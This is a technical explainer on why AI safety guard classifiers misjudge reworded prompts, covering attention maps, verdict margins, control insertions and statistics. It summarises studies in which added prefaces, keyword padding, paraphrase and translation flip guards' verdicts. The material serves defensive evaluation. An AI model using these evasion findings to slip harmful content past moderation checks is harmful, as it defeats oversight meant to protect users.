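# Using attention maps to diagnose why safety classifiers misjudge altered prompts

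## How guard models reach a verdict and how altered text changes it

A guard model is a classifier that labels text entering or leaving an AI chat system as safe or unsafe. It is separate from the chat model it protects, and the surrounding software uses its label to decide, for example, whether to block a prompt or withhold a reply. A guard can label a harmful prompt correctly and then pass a reworded copy that any human reader would take to mean the same thing. To find out why, researchers run both versions through the guard and compare its internal computations, mainly its attention weights and hidden states. An attention weight is the share, between 0 and 1, that one position in the text gives to another when the model gathers information. A hidden state is a vector that represents a position partway through the computation. An attention map is a table or heat map of attention weights.

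### Two designs

Many guards are language models that a developer has fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to answer a moderation instruction with a fixed word. For *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) collected 13,997 labelled prompts and responses and used three quarters of them to fine-tune Llama 2 7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model. Llama Guard's input contains a list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chat model's replies, the conversation itself, and a description of the output format. Because the categories are part of the input, an operator can change them without retraining the model. The first output token is "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line names the violated categories. Software can also derive a continuous score from the probability of that first token.

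*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) trained one model to detect harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. Open guard models at the time did reasonably well on direct harmful requests but much worse on disguised ones, so the 86,759 training items include both harmful and harmless disguised prompts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) added a third label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

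The other design is older and usually much smaller. It uses an encoder from the family of BERT, a model Google released in 2018, to turn text into vectors, and it generates no text. A classification head, a small set of weights at the end, converts one of those vectors into class probabilities. *Overflip* (2026) covers nine lightweight guards of 22 million to 596 million parameters. Most are descendants of BERT, such as the 22M and 86M versions of Llama Prompt Guard 2. They have a narrower task than Llama Guard, which is to detect jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training), prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input), or both. Five of the nine let at least one malicious prompt through after the text grew longer.

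The designs can overlap. One version of Qwen3Guard, which checks replies while the chat model is still writing them, puts classification heads on top of a language model.

### Errors, thresholds and the verdict margin

A false negative is a harmful text that the guard labels safe, and a false positive is a harmless text that it labels unsafe. The threshold is the score at which the software starts to treat a text as unsafe. Lowering it reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and no setting suits every user. In strict mode, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has an F1 score (a combined measure of false negatives and false positives, with 100 as the best) of 91.4 on the prompts of one benchmark, Aegis, and 68.9 on those of another, ToxicChat. In loose mode, it scores 76.0 on Aegis and 82.8 on ToxicChat. The model's weights are identical in both modes, but the benchmarks are labeled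 by different standards of what counts as unsafe.

A flip is a case that the guard judges correctly in the original and wrongly after the alteration. Counting flips is simple, but a flip is all or nothing, and work on a model's internals needs a finer measure. That measure is the verdict margin, the guard's raw score (or logit) for "unsafe" minus its raw score for "safe":

```
m = logit(unsafe) − logit(safe) = log( p(unsafe) / p(safe) )
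```

With two labels, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a margin of m = 0, and a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a margin of about 2.2, so an operator who blocks only at 0.9 or above requires at least that margin. If a guard also has a "controversial" label, the operator first has to decide how to treat that label.

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports a guard model's safety scores for two harmless replies. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." scored 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." scored 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The margin rises from about −3.9 for the first reply to about +0.4 for the second. The word "unsafe" in the second reply may explain the change, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

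The margin also shows changes that are hard to see in the probability. A fall from 8 to 4 lowers the probability of "unsafe" only from 0.9997 to 0.98, so the label stays the same even though the margin has halved. The training data partly determines where zero falls on this scale. When the Qwen Team doubled the proportion of safe examples in a balanced set, the resulting model changed its label for some borderline texts from unsafe to safe.

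### What happens between the text and the verdict

Both designs are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned in training. In the basic BERT model, this vector has 768 entries, according to *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021). A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. The vector at a given position and layer is called the hidden state.

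A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and it does so through several attention heads that work side by side. Each head multiplies the hidden state at every position by three learned matrices, which gives three vectors per position:

- The query is the pattern that a position matches against the others.
- The key is the pattern that a position offers for matching.
- The value is the content that a position passes on.

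For a position i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each position j and divides it by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head's output at i is the sum of the values in those proportions:

```
score(i, j)  = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d
weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))
output(i)    = Σⱼ weight(i, j) · vⱼ

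for all positions at once:  softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V
```

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores would put nearly all the weight on a single token, so attention divides them by √d. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the result as a mixture of values weighted by relevance. The weights show how much each value contributes to the mixture, but not what it contains.

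An attention map shows the weight(i, j) entries for one head, or their average over several heads. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a guard built on it produces 1,024 maps for each text.

The other part of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs both add their outputs to the hidden state, so the state that produces the verdict contains the summed contributions of every layer. Attention maps don't show the contributions from the MLPs.

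### The readout position

The model computes its verdict from one token position, the readout position, which differs between the two designs. Llama Guard and its relatives are causal decoders, so each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Only the last position can draw on the entire input, and the model uses it to predict the next token, here "safe" or "unsafe". In Llama Guard's input, the description of the output format comes after the conversation, so the readout position is in the instructions rather than the user's text. The user's text can affect the verdict only if attention heads carry information from it to the readout position, either directly or through positions in between.

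The streaming version of Qwen3Guard follows the same logic but produces a different output. The Qwen Team trained it to classify a prompt at a single token, the marker that closes the user's turn. It classifies a reply at every token, so the readout position moves with the text.

Every position in an encoder attends in both directions, so a classifier could in principle read its verdict from any of them. BERT-type classifiers place a special classification token, with no content of its own, at the front and feed its final hidden state to the classification head. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) points out that this token has to carry everything the classifier needs from the whole sequence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites work in which other tokens and intermediate layers held useful information that the classification token's final state had lost. An altered prompt could therefore change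 an encoder's verdict even though the evidence of harm is still present at other positions.

Accuracy can depend heavily on the token position at which a classifier is applied. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a language model's hidden states as input. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a probe of the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B was right 65% of the time at the last template token and 43% at the last token of the user's message. On llmail, a set of email injection attacks, the order reversed, with 29% at the template token and 71% at the user's last token. The prompts and the chat model were the same at both positions.

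### Families of alteration

A perturbed input is a text altered to change the guard's verdict without changing its harmful or harmless meaning. Most alterations fall into five families, which differ in how they affect the token sequence.

| Family | What changes in the text | What happens to the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Added suffix | Extra text follows the original | The original tokens keep their positions |
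| Word substitution | Synonyms or misspellings replace single words | Most tokens still line up |
| Sentence rewriting | A paraphrase or translation replaces whole sentences | Few tokens line up |
| Inserted cue | A phrase before or inside the text suggests a harmless or harmful setting | Everything after the phrase moves back |
| Softer wording | Milder or more professional terms replace blunt ones | The changes are local, often with a few more tokens |

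In a causal decoder, tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so a suffix cannot change the hidden state of any token before it. The suffix affects the verdict only through its own tokens and the template text after them, including the readout position. A cue at the front can change the hidden state of every token that follows. In an encoder, an addition anywhere can change the hidden state at every position.

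### How far guards fail on altered and unfamiliar text

The cleanest figures come from alterations that leave the judged text intact. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) put fixed sentences before or after 600 replies from chat models. A preface claiming an educational setting flipped Llama Guard 4's verdict on 34 (12.3%) of the 277 harmful replies that the model had labelled correctly. Nearly all of these flips recurred in each of three repeats, so random variation is unlikely to explain them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b changed at most 1.2% of its correct verdicts under any added text, less than the 1.5% rate at which its verdicts varied on identical input. A claim about the setting arguably changes the message, but comments that made no new claim still flipped 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts, above its measured noise of 0.3%.

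Paraphrasing produces higher flip rates, but the evidence is weaker. Pinneri and Louizos tested six guards on sets of reworded responses and counted a set as flipped if at least one paraphrase crossed the threshold. Fewer than 1% of sets flipped when the guard had confidently labelled the original safe, compared with 36% to 75% when it had confidently labelled the original unsafe. Under this counting rule, the flip rate rises as more paraphrases are added to each set. Round values such as 50, 60 and 75% also suggest there were few unsafe originals. The same 4-billion-parameter model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the original meaning.

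In one large test, however, rewording had very little effect. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) studied 19 guards that judge an AI agent's next action, and altered only the user's request. Six kinds of English rewording shifted no general-purpose guard's results by more than 1.4 percentage points beyond a placebo that changed only the spacing. Translation had a larger effect, changing up to 12.1% of verdicts for one specialised guard on Swahili. Both were probably easier tests than rewriting the harmful text itself, because the action under judgement stayed the same and only its context varied. Some individual changes were also much larger than the averages. With one instruction in Turkish, a guard went from blocking 12% of the agent's steps to 92%.

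Guard models can be much less accurate on unfamiliar prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. The new set is small, with a margin of error of 8.2 points, and some of its labels are debatable. In one prompt, a self-described vendor asks how to get access to a vendor database, and a guard that allows the question is not clearly wrong. The new prompts are also different requests, not rewrites of the public ones, so the drop is not a flip rate and does not isolate the effect of wording.

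Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts, though the data cannot prove it. A guard may also rely on a shortcut, a surface feature that predicted the label in training, instead of the prompt's meaning. The Qwen Team tried to prevent this by pairing unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same sentence structure, so that a common verb such as "make" would not by itself predict the label "unsafe". Fomin found signs of a broader shortcut in probes trained on 18 datasets. Their AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one, was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from features of the hidden states with 96.6% accuracy. Several of the datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so recognising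 the source was often enough to get the label right.

These percentages don't show where in the model an error arises. When a guard labels an original prompt correctly and its altered version wrongly, the model's weights are the same in both runs, so the cause must lie in how the model processes the two texts. The heads at the readout position may attend less to the harmful words. Or they may attend to those words just as much, but the hidden states there have changed, or an MLP near the end adds a contribution that outweighs that of the heads. Attention heat maps, which researchers have drawn for Llama Guard, can show the first change directly, though whether a shift in attention explains a verdict is disputed. The other two changes can leave the map at the readout position almost unchanged.

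## Choosing the pairs of inputs and the controls

To tell these causes apart, researchers need many pairs of original and altered prompts, along with control versions of the same originals that contain a neutral edit. A single prompt whose verdict flipped is not enough, because almost any edit changes the attention weights and hidden states somewhere in the guard. Researchers also need to know that each changed verdict is an error and that the alteration caused it.

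### Checking that the label survives

If an alteration changes what a text means, the guard may be right to change its verdict, so someone has to confirm that the true label still holds. Automatic checks can do this poorly. Pinneri and Louizos tested the model that approved their paraphrases on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. The model approved about 300 pairs as equal in meaning, but people had rated 108 of them below 4, the score for sentences with only minor differences. Most of the 108 were near misses, with only 18 rated below 3. Accepting only the model's most confident approvals raised its precision from 64% to 92%, but the model then found fewer than 7% of the true paraphrases.

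In one pair published by Pinneri and Louizos, Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Don't let anyone in." a safety score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access." a score of 0.90. The second sentence lets authorised people in, so the two are not quite equivalent. The first also appears harmless, in which case the guard misjudged it and scored the second correctly. Pinneri and Louizos were measuring consistency, so they compared the guard's verdict on each paraphrase with its verdict on the original and counted changes in either direction. Diagnosing errors requires an independent label for both texts, ideally from people who cannot see the guard's verdicts.

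The label can also change when the judged text stays the same and only its context varies. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then an unsafe one, and asked guards to classify the reply. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies labelled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard, but only 0.4 for Nvidia's NemoGuard, which has a separate template for judging replies. This design keeps the reply constant, but someone still has to label each reply in both settings, because "Yes, that will work" can be harmless after one question and harmful after another.

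### Correct originals and unflipped pairs

A flip counts only if the guard judged the original correctly, and a study of keyword bias shows how easily earlier errors get mixed in. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, searched guards' training data for words that go with one label much more than the other. They scored each word w against each label y by local mutual information:

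```
LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )
```

A word or punctuation mark scores high for a label if it is common and makes that label more likely than usual. In WildGuard's training data, the top five for the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe prompts in that data are often questions, while harmful ones tend to be commands.

Tasawong and colleagues then added up to 100 safe-associated words to the end of 683 harmful prompts. Wrong "safe" verdicts reached 135 for NemoGuard and 20 for WildGuard. Both counts probably include prompts that the guards missed even without the added words. On the same benchmark, NemoGuard caught 94.2% of the harmful prompts and WildGuard caught 99.2%, which implies about 40 and 5 such misses, respectively. The added words could therefore explain roughly 95 of NemoGuard's misses and 15 of WildGuard's.

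Altered prompts that the guard still catches belong in the set too. If attention to the harmful words falls by a third both in the prompts the guard misses and in those it catches, the fall does not explain the misses. A researcher who kept only the misses would not be able to discover this.

The originals in flipped and unflipped pairs may also have started at different distances from the decision threshold. Pinneri and Louizos found that when the original's safety score was between 0.25 and 0.75, 24% to 83% of paraphrase sets contained at least one flip, depending on the guard. The same internal shift can flip a prompt that starts near the threshold but not one that starts further away. Researchers can control for this by comparing flipped and unflipped pairs whose originals were similarly far from the threshold.

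### Control insertions

Attention weights sum to 1, so new text takes some weight away from the original words even if their attention scores stay the same, an effect researchers call dilution. New text also lengthens the prompt and may change the position of the harmful request. A control insertion, which is neutral text of similar length in the same place, shows how much of the change would have happened with any addition.

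A control at the end of a prompt is a poor match for an alteration at the front, because some models judge a passage differently depending on where it appears. Lek and colleagues placed the decisive safety cue at the start, middle or end of a prompt and added increasing amounts of filler. Several guards became much less accurate when the cue came early in a long prompt. Chat models trained to resist prompt injection can have the opposite weakness. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), such models rejected harmless tasks less than 10% of the time when the tasks were in the usual position and up to 90% of the time when they were at the end of the prompt.

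Length has to match in the guard's own tokens, because two ten-word sentences can differ by several tokens, and two guards may split the same sentence differently. Punctuation and line breaks should match too. Any single neutral sentence may have some effect, so using several is safer. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested three neutral sentences in place of their refusal sentences. At least one of the three flipped WildGuard's verdict on 0.71% of harmful replies, compared with 37.72% for the refusals.

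Tasawong and colleagues used random words from the guard's vocabulary as their control. This controls for the number of added words but not for how common they are, since "What" and "How" are far more common than a typical vocabulary entry. Equally common words with no link to either label would have separated the effect of that link from the effect of familiarity.

Substitutions and rewrites add little or no text, so their control is a neutral edit of similar size. If an alteration replaces three words in the harmful request, the control can replace three other words with close synonyms. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's spacing-only placebo is a weaker control because it measures how much verdicts vary when only the spacing changes, not when the wording does.

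### When spelling changes the tokens

A tokenizer usually stores a common word as one token and breaks an unfamiliar spelling into fragments. In a hypothetical example, changing one letter of "password" splits it into three tokens and moves the next word two positions later, though the actual split depends on the tokenizer.

| Position | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reset | reset |
| 2 | my | my |
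| 3 | password | pass |
| 4 | today | w |
| 5 | | 0rd |
| 6 | | today |

Subtracting one attention map from the other, position by position, would compare "today" with "w". The usual fix is to record which characters each token covers, group the tokens by word, and add up the attention weights from the readout position to each group. If the fragments' weights are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.04, their total of 0.11 can be compared with the weight on the whole word.

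Even the total attention on the fragments is not quite comparable to the attention on the original word. If three fragments each had the same attention score as the original word, together they would receive up to three times its weight, so the total could stay level even if every fragment scored lower than the original word. The guard can also no longer use the embedding it learned for "password" and must piece the word together from its fragments. A good control is to misspell a harmless word in the same prompt so that it breaks into the same number of tokens.

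Paraphrases and translations usually leave too few matching words for this kind of alignment. Researchers can still compare larger regions, such as the whole request or the guard's instructions, and they can compare the hidden states at the readout position, which exists in both runs.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A safety classifier catches 180 unsafe prompts in their original form. Researchers then run each prompt twice more, once with an alteration and once, as a control, with neutral text of the same length in the same place. The classifier misses 60 of the altered prompts and 12 of the controls.

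| | Caught with neutral text | Missed with neutral text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught after the alteration | 116 | 4 | 120 |
| Missed after the alteration | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Total | 168 | 12 | 180 |

The 116 prompts caught both times and the 8 missed both times don't favour either edit. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the other two cells. If the two edits were equally harmful, the 56 prompts in those cells should split about evenly. The statistic measures how far they depart from an even split:

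```
χ² = (52 − 4)² / (52 + 4) = 2304 / 56 ≈ 41.1
```

With one degree of freedom, a test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and a value of 41 would arise by chance less than once in a billion trials. The miss rate is 33.3% after the alteration and 6.7% after the neutral text, a difference of 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 19.5 to 33.8).

This result supports the claim that the alteration made this guard miss more of these prompts than neutral text of the same length did. Differences between prompts can't account for the gap, because every prompt received both edits. The test does not show which property of the alteration mattered, or whether attention was involved, since a guard misled through its MLPs would produce the same result.

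The control also corrects for a bias in how the researchers chose the prompts. The guard had judged all 180 correctly before any edits, so editing them could lower its accuracy but not raise it. Some of the 12 prompts it missed with neutral text were probably borderline, and almost any change would have flipped the verdict. Without the control, the researchers would have attributed all 60 misses to the alteration.

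McNemar's test assumes that the prompts are independent. If the researchers had written all 180 from 20 templates, the effective sample size would be closer to 20, and 41 would be much weaker evidence than it appears.

The 52 prompts that the guard missed only after the alteration are the most useful cases for the later work on its internals, and the 116 it caught both times are the natural comparison group. The 8 it missed both times are poor evidence about the alteration, since neutral text was enough to cause the error.

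### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Guards make the opposite error when they flag a harmless prompt because it contains a word they associate with attacks or violence. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set, NotInject, to measure this. They looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in prompt injections than in ordinary prompts, and a language model and three human raters narrowed the list. The model then wrote harmless sentences around 113 of these trigger words, and people checked the results. The set has 339 harmless prompts, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words, so any alarm is a false positive.

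The four open injection detectors from 2024 did badly on it. The best, ProtectAIv2, wrongly flagged 24% of the prompts with one trigger word, 52% with two and 54% with three. Lek and colleagues later ran general-purpose guards on the same prompts and found far fewer false positives. The table gives each rate and the number of prompts it is based on.

| Guard | 1 trigger word | 2 trigger words | 3 trigger words |
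|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% (2) | 5.31% (6) | 10.62% (12) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% (0) | 0.88% (1) | 3.54% (4) |
| WildGuard | 0.88% (1) | 0.88% (1) | 2.65% (3) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 2.65% (3) |
| NemoGuard | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 1.77% (2) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0.88% (1) |
| ShieldGemma | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |

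Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard themselves. Only Granite Guardian's increase is large enough to take seriously on its own. Qwen3Guard's rise from 0 to 4 prompts would happen by chance about one time in eight. The three groups also contain different prompts, with a different mix of topics. Everyday questions make up 58 of the 113 prompts with one trigger word but only 19 of those with three, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41. The increases could therefore reflect the topic as well as the number of trigger words.

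A guard that wrongly flags few NotInject prompts may still flag harmless prompts with other alarming words, because NotInject's trigger words come from injection attacks and most of these guards are meant to detect harmful content. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito, WildGuard wrongly flagged 23%, Qwen3Guard-8B flagged 20% and Llama Guard 3 flagged 5%.

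Tasawong and colleagues found a similar pattern in WildGuard's results across six benchmarks. The prompts WildGuard flagged as harmful were in fact harmful 98% of the time on XSTest, where safe prompts have about the same share of safe-associated words as its training data, but only 40% of the time on ORBench, where that share is half as large. The benchmarks also differ in their labelling standards and in how many prompts are harmful, so the keywords may not be the whole cause. Counting keywords alone would have missed most of the harmful prompts in XSTest, because they contain more safe-associated than harm-associated words, but WildGuard caught 91.5% of them.

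They tried to separate the influence of a prompt's vocabulary from that of its meaning by shuffling its words, which destroys most of the meaning. They then subtracted part of the guard's score for the shuffled copy from its score for the original, subtracting more when the prompt had more keywords. At full strength, the correction for harm-associated words raised WildGuard's average precision from 69.2% to 75.0%, but the share of harmful prompts WildGuard caught fell from 93.6% to 86.3% because some of its correct verdicts had depended on the same words as its false alarms.

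To diagnose a single false alarm, researchers need a closer match than any of these benchmarks offers. ProtectAIv2 flagged the harmless question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" as an injection. The matching version would replace only "ignore" with a word such as "postpone", provided that both words take up the same number of tokens. *The Illusion of Intent* applies the reverse design to probes, keeping the vocabulary and changing the intent. The true label then changes too, so a guard that gives both prompts the same verdict has misjudged one of them.

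## Measuring where attention goes and how it shifts

After preparing the pairs and controls, researchers run each text through the guard and record the guard's attention weights. Making the runs comparable is the hard part, because the altered text usually has more tokens, which dilutes the weights on the original ones.

### From two runs to comparable weights

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the original, the altered text and the control through the guard, with the same template and the same list of forbidden categories.
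2. Save the attention weights of every layer and head.
3. Pick the readout position (the last input token or, in a BERT-type guard, the classification token).
4. Sort the tokens into groups: the guard's instructions and policy, the original content (with the harmful words as a subgroup), and the added text.
5. Compare the weight on each group across the runs, one head at a time.

Saving attention weights takes a lot of memory. Fast implementations of attention never store the full map, so researchers have to switch to a slower "eager" version that does. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that switching raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes on an input of 2,048 tokens. Their method needed only the last token's row of each map, and saving just that row would avoid most of the increase. For Llama 2 7B, which has 1,024 heads,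 the full maps for an input of that length contain about 4.3 billion weights, while the last rows contain 2.1 million. Methods that trace attention through several layers still need the full maps.

Sorting tokens into groups is easy to get wrong. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that looks for prompt injections by measuring how much attention a chat model's last token gives to its instructions. Kawasaki and Lee found that the detector's public code inserted the start-of-text marker twice for most of the models. This moved every later token one place further along than the code expected, so the group boundaries were wrong. Listing the tokens in each group before calculating anything would catch such an error.

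Averaging over heads can hide the shift researchers are looking for. Suppose one head's weight on the harmful words falls from 0.6 to 0.2 while another's rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The average is 0.4 both before and after. Hung and colleagues saw attention move away from the instructions only in some heads, and they kept only the heads whose attention to the instructions fell by a wide margin under attack.

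That rule leaves out heads whose attention shifts the other way. Kawasaki and Lee examined every head of a small Qwen2 model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of AI agents that use tools. Under attack, 41.7% of the heads put a larger share of their attention on the instructions. The sample was small, and about a quarter of the heads had no stable direction when Kawasaki and Lee resampled the data, so the result is weak evidence about any single head.

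If researchers tested 1,024 attention heads separately at the 5% level, about 51 would appear to have changed even if none had. They can guard against this by choosing heads on half of the prompt pairs and measuring the shift on the other half.

### Three measures of a shift

The simplest measure is the share of attention that a group of tokens G receives from the readout position r:

```
share(G) = Σ weight(r, j)   for all tokens j in G
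```

Groups with more tokens tend to receive larger shares of attention. If a guard's policy has 300 tokens and the user's request has 20, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the policy 15 times as much as the request. Dividing each share by the number of tokens in the group makes the two groups comparable.

Researchers also differ in what they divide by. Hung and colleagues describe their score as the total weight on the instructions, but according to Kawasaki and Lee, the public code calculates a ratio:

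```
focus = A(I) / ( A(I) + A(D) )
```

A(I) is the weight on the instructions and A(D) is the weight on the data the model has to process. The ratio leaves out template and special tokens, but it still tends to fall as the data gets longer. Kawasaki and Lee averaged it over the selected heads and tested it on five chat models. The mean AUC was 0.97 on a set of short prompts and 0.57, close to chance, on the much longer AgentDojo inputs. Length may not be the only reason for the drop, because the AgentDojo inputs also have a different structure, and there were only 51 of them.

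The second measure, entropy, shows how widely a head spreads its attention:

```
H = − Σⱼ weight(r, j) · log₂ weight(r, j)
```

The entropy of a head's attention weights is 0 bits when one token receives all the weight and log₂ n bits when n tokens receive equal weights. It rises if the head goes from concentrating on the harmful words to spreading its attention over the whole prompt. But entropy doesn't depend on which tokens receive the weight. If a head moved all its attention from one harmful token to one harmless token, the entropy would be 0 both before and after.

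The Jensen-Shannon divergence would detect that move. It compares two distributions, P and Q, with their average, M:

```
M = (P + Q) / 2
JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P · log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q · log₂(Q / M)
```

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they put weight on entirely different tokens. P and Q need the same entries in the same order, so researchers must first align the words or groups of the two texts. They can include the added text as an entry with zero weight in the original, or leave it out and rescale the other weights to sum to 1. The two options can give very different results.

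### A worked example of dilution

Suppose a head at the readout position sees one harmful token with an attention score of 3 and three neutral tokens with scores of 1. An alteration then adds six more tokens with scores of 1. The harmful token's weight changes as follows:

```
before:  e³ / (e³ + 3e¹) = 20.1 / 28.2 ≈ 0.71
after:   e³ / (e³ + 9e¹) = 20.1 / 44.6 ≈ 0.45
```

The harmful token would look much fainter on a heat map. But its score is still 3, and it still receives e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight as any neutral token.

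Dilution also affects the other two measures. Entropy rises from 1.3 to 2.7 bits. Dividing it by its maximum, log₂ n, is a common correction for length, but the result still rises from 0.66 to 0.82. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.21 if the added tokens count as an entry and 0 if researchers leave them out and rescale the remaining weights.

Rescaling works because dilution shrinks all the original weights by the same factor. The harmful token's share of the weight on the original four tokens is 0.71 in both runs. Another option is to take the logarithm of the ratio between two weights from the same run. The softmax denominator cancels, which leaves the difference between the two attention scores:

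```
log( weight(r, h) / weight(r, n) ) = score(r, h) − score(r, n)
```

Here h is the harmful token and n is a neutral one. The difference is 2 in both runs. The table adds two cases that involve another effect besides dilution.

| Case | Harmful token's weight | Share among the original four tokens | Ratio to an original neutral token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.71 | 0.71 | 7.4 |
| Six tokens added, each with a score of 1 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 7.4 |
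| Six tokens added, each with a score of 2 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 7.4 |
| Six tokens added with scores of 1, and the harmful token's score falls to 2 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 2.7 |

The harmful token's weight is similar in the last two cases, but for different reasons. In one, the added text attracts more attention than neutral text would. In the other, the head has become less responsive to the harmful token itself, which is visible only in the two right-hand columns.

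Those columns cannot separate the second case from the third, so researchers also need the control insertion. If six neutral tokens lower the weight to 0.45 and the alteration lowers it to 0.28, the added text has drawn more attention than its length explains.

The control also corrects for position by moving the harmful words as far from the readout position as the altered prompt does. In Llama models and many other decoders, the attention score depends partly on the distance between two tokens, so text added between the harmful words and the readout position can change their scores regardless of its content.

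Hung and colleagues had no such control. To select heads, they made attacked inputs by appending text to normal sentences, so part of the fall in attention to the instructions may be dilution from the added text. Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested this detector and four others in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, using the same template for attacks and harmless controls. They warn that differences in length and wording may still have affected the scores.

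Dilution can also be the real cause of an error. A head mixes value vectors according to their actual attention weights, so a harmful token contributes less at a weight of 0.45 than at 0.71. Dilution alone could make a guard miss a long harmful prompt. If so, neutral padding of the same length should cause the same miss.

### Attention sinks

Much of the weight in attention maps goes to attention sinks, which are tokens with little meaning. The usual sink is the first token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that this token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models.

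Part of the reason is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head must assign its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks did not appear in models of up to a billion parameters when this constraint was removed. Adding a learned sink to a standard model to absorb the surplus weight helps only partly. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the learned sink took up much of the weight in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others.

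A sink can reverse the apparent direction of a shift. In this invented example, the request's share of all attention rises, but its share of the attention outside the sink falls:

| | First token | Harmful request | Other tokens | Request's share without the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Altered | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Both figures are valid. The first measures how much weight the head gives the request, and the second compares that weight with the weight on the other meaningful tokens. Researchers can treat sinks as a separate group and report both figures.

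Text added at the front of a prompt may also draw attention away from the original opening words simply because they no longer come first. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that models often use several initial tokens as attention sinks, possibly because their training texts had no consistent first token. If a guard does this, the added phrase may become the sink. Putting a neutral phrase in the same place would show whether this happens.

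### Weighting attention by the value vectors

A large weight has little effect if the value vector it multiplies is close to zero. Researchers can account for this by measuring the length of the weighted vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, defined the measure as

```
size(i, j) = weight(i, j) · ‖f(xⱼ)‖
```

where f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it, and the double bars stand for its length. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.5 scores 0.3, while a token with a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 2 scores 0.6.

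Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The classification token, the separator token, commas and full stops had large attention weights, but their contributions were generally small. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator token, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

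Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights were no smaller on average. Neutral padding consists mostly of common words, so in a guard built on BERT it could take attention weight away from the harmful words while adding little to the head's output.

Vectors also have a direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, included direction by measuring how far each token's weighted vector points the same way as the combined output o:

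```
contribution(i, j) = weight(i, j) · ( ‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖ ) · cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)
```

Here vⱼ is the transformed value vector. The contributions sum to 1, but some can be negative, meaning the token's vector points away from the output.

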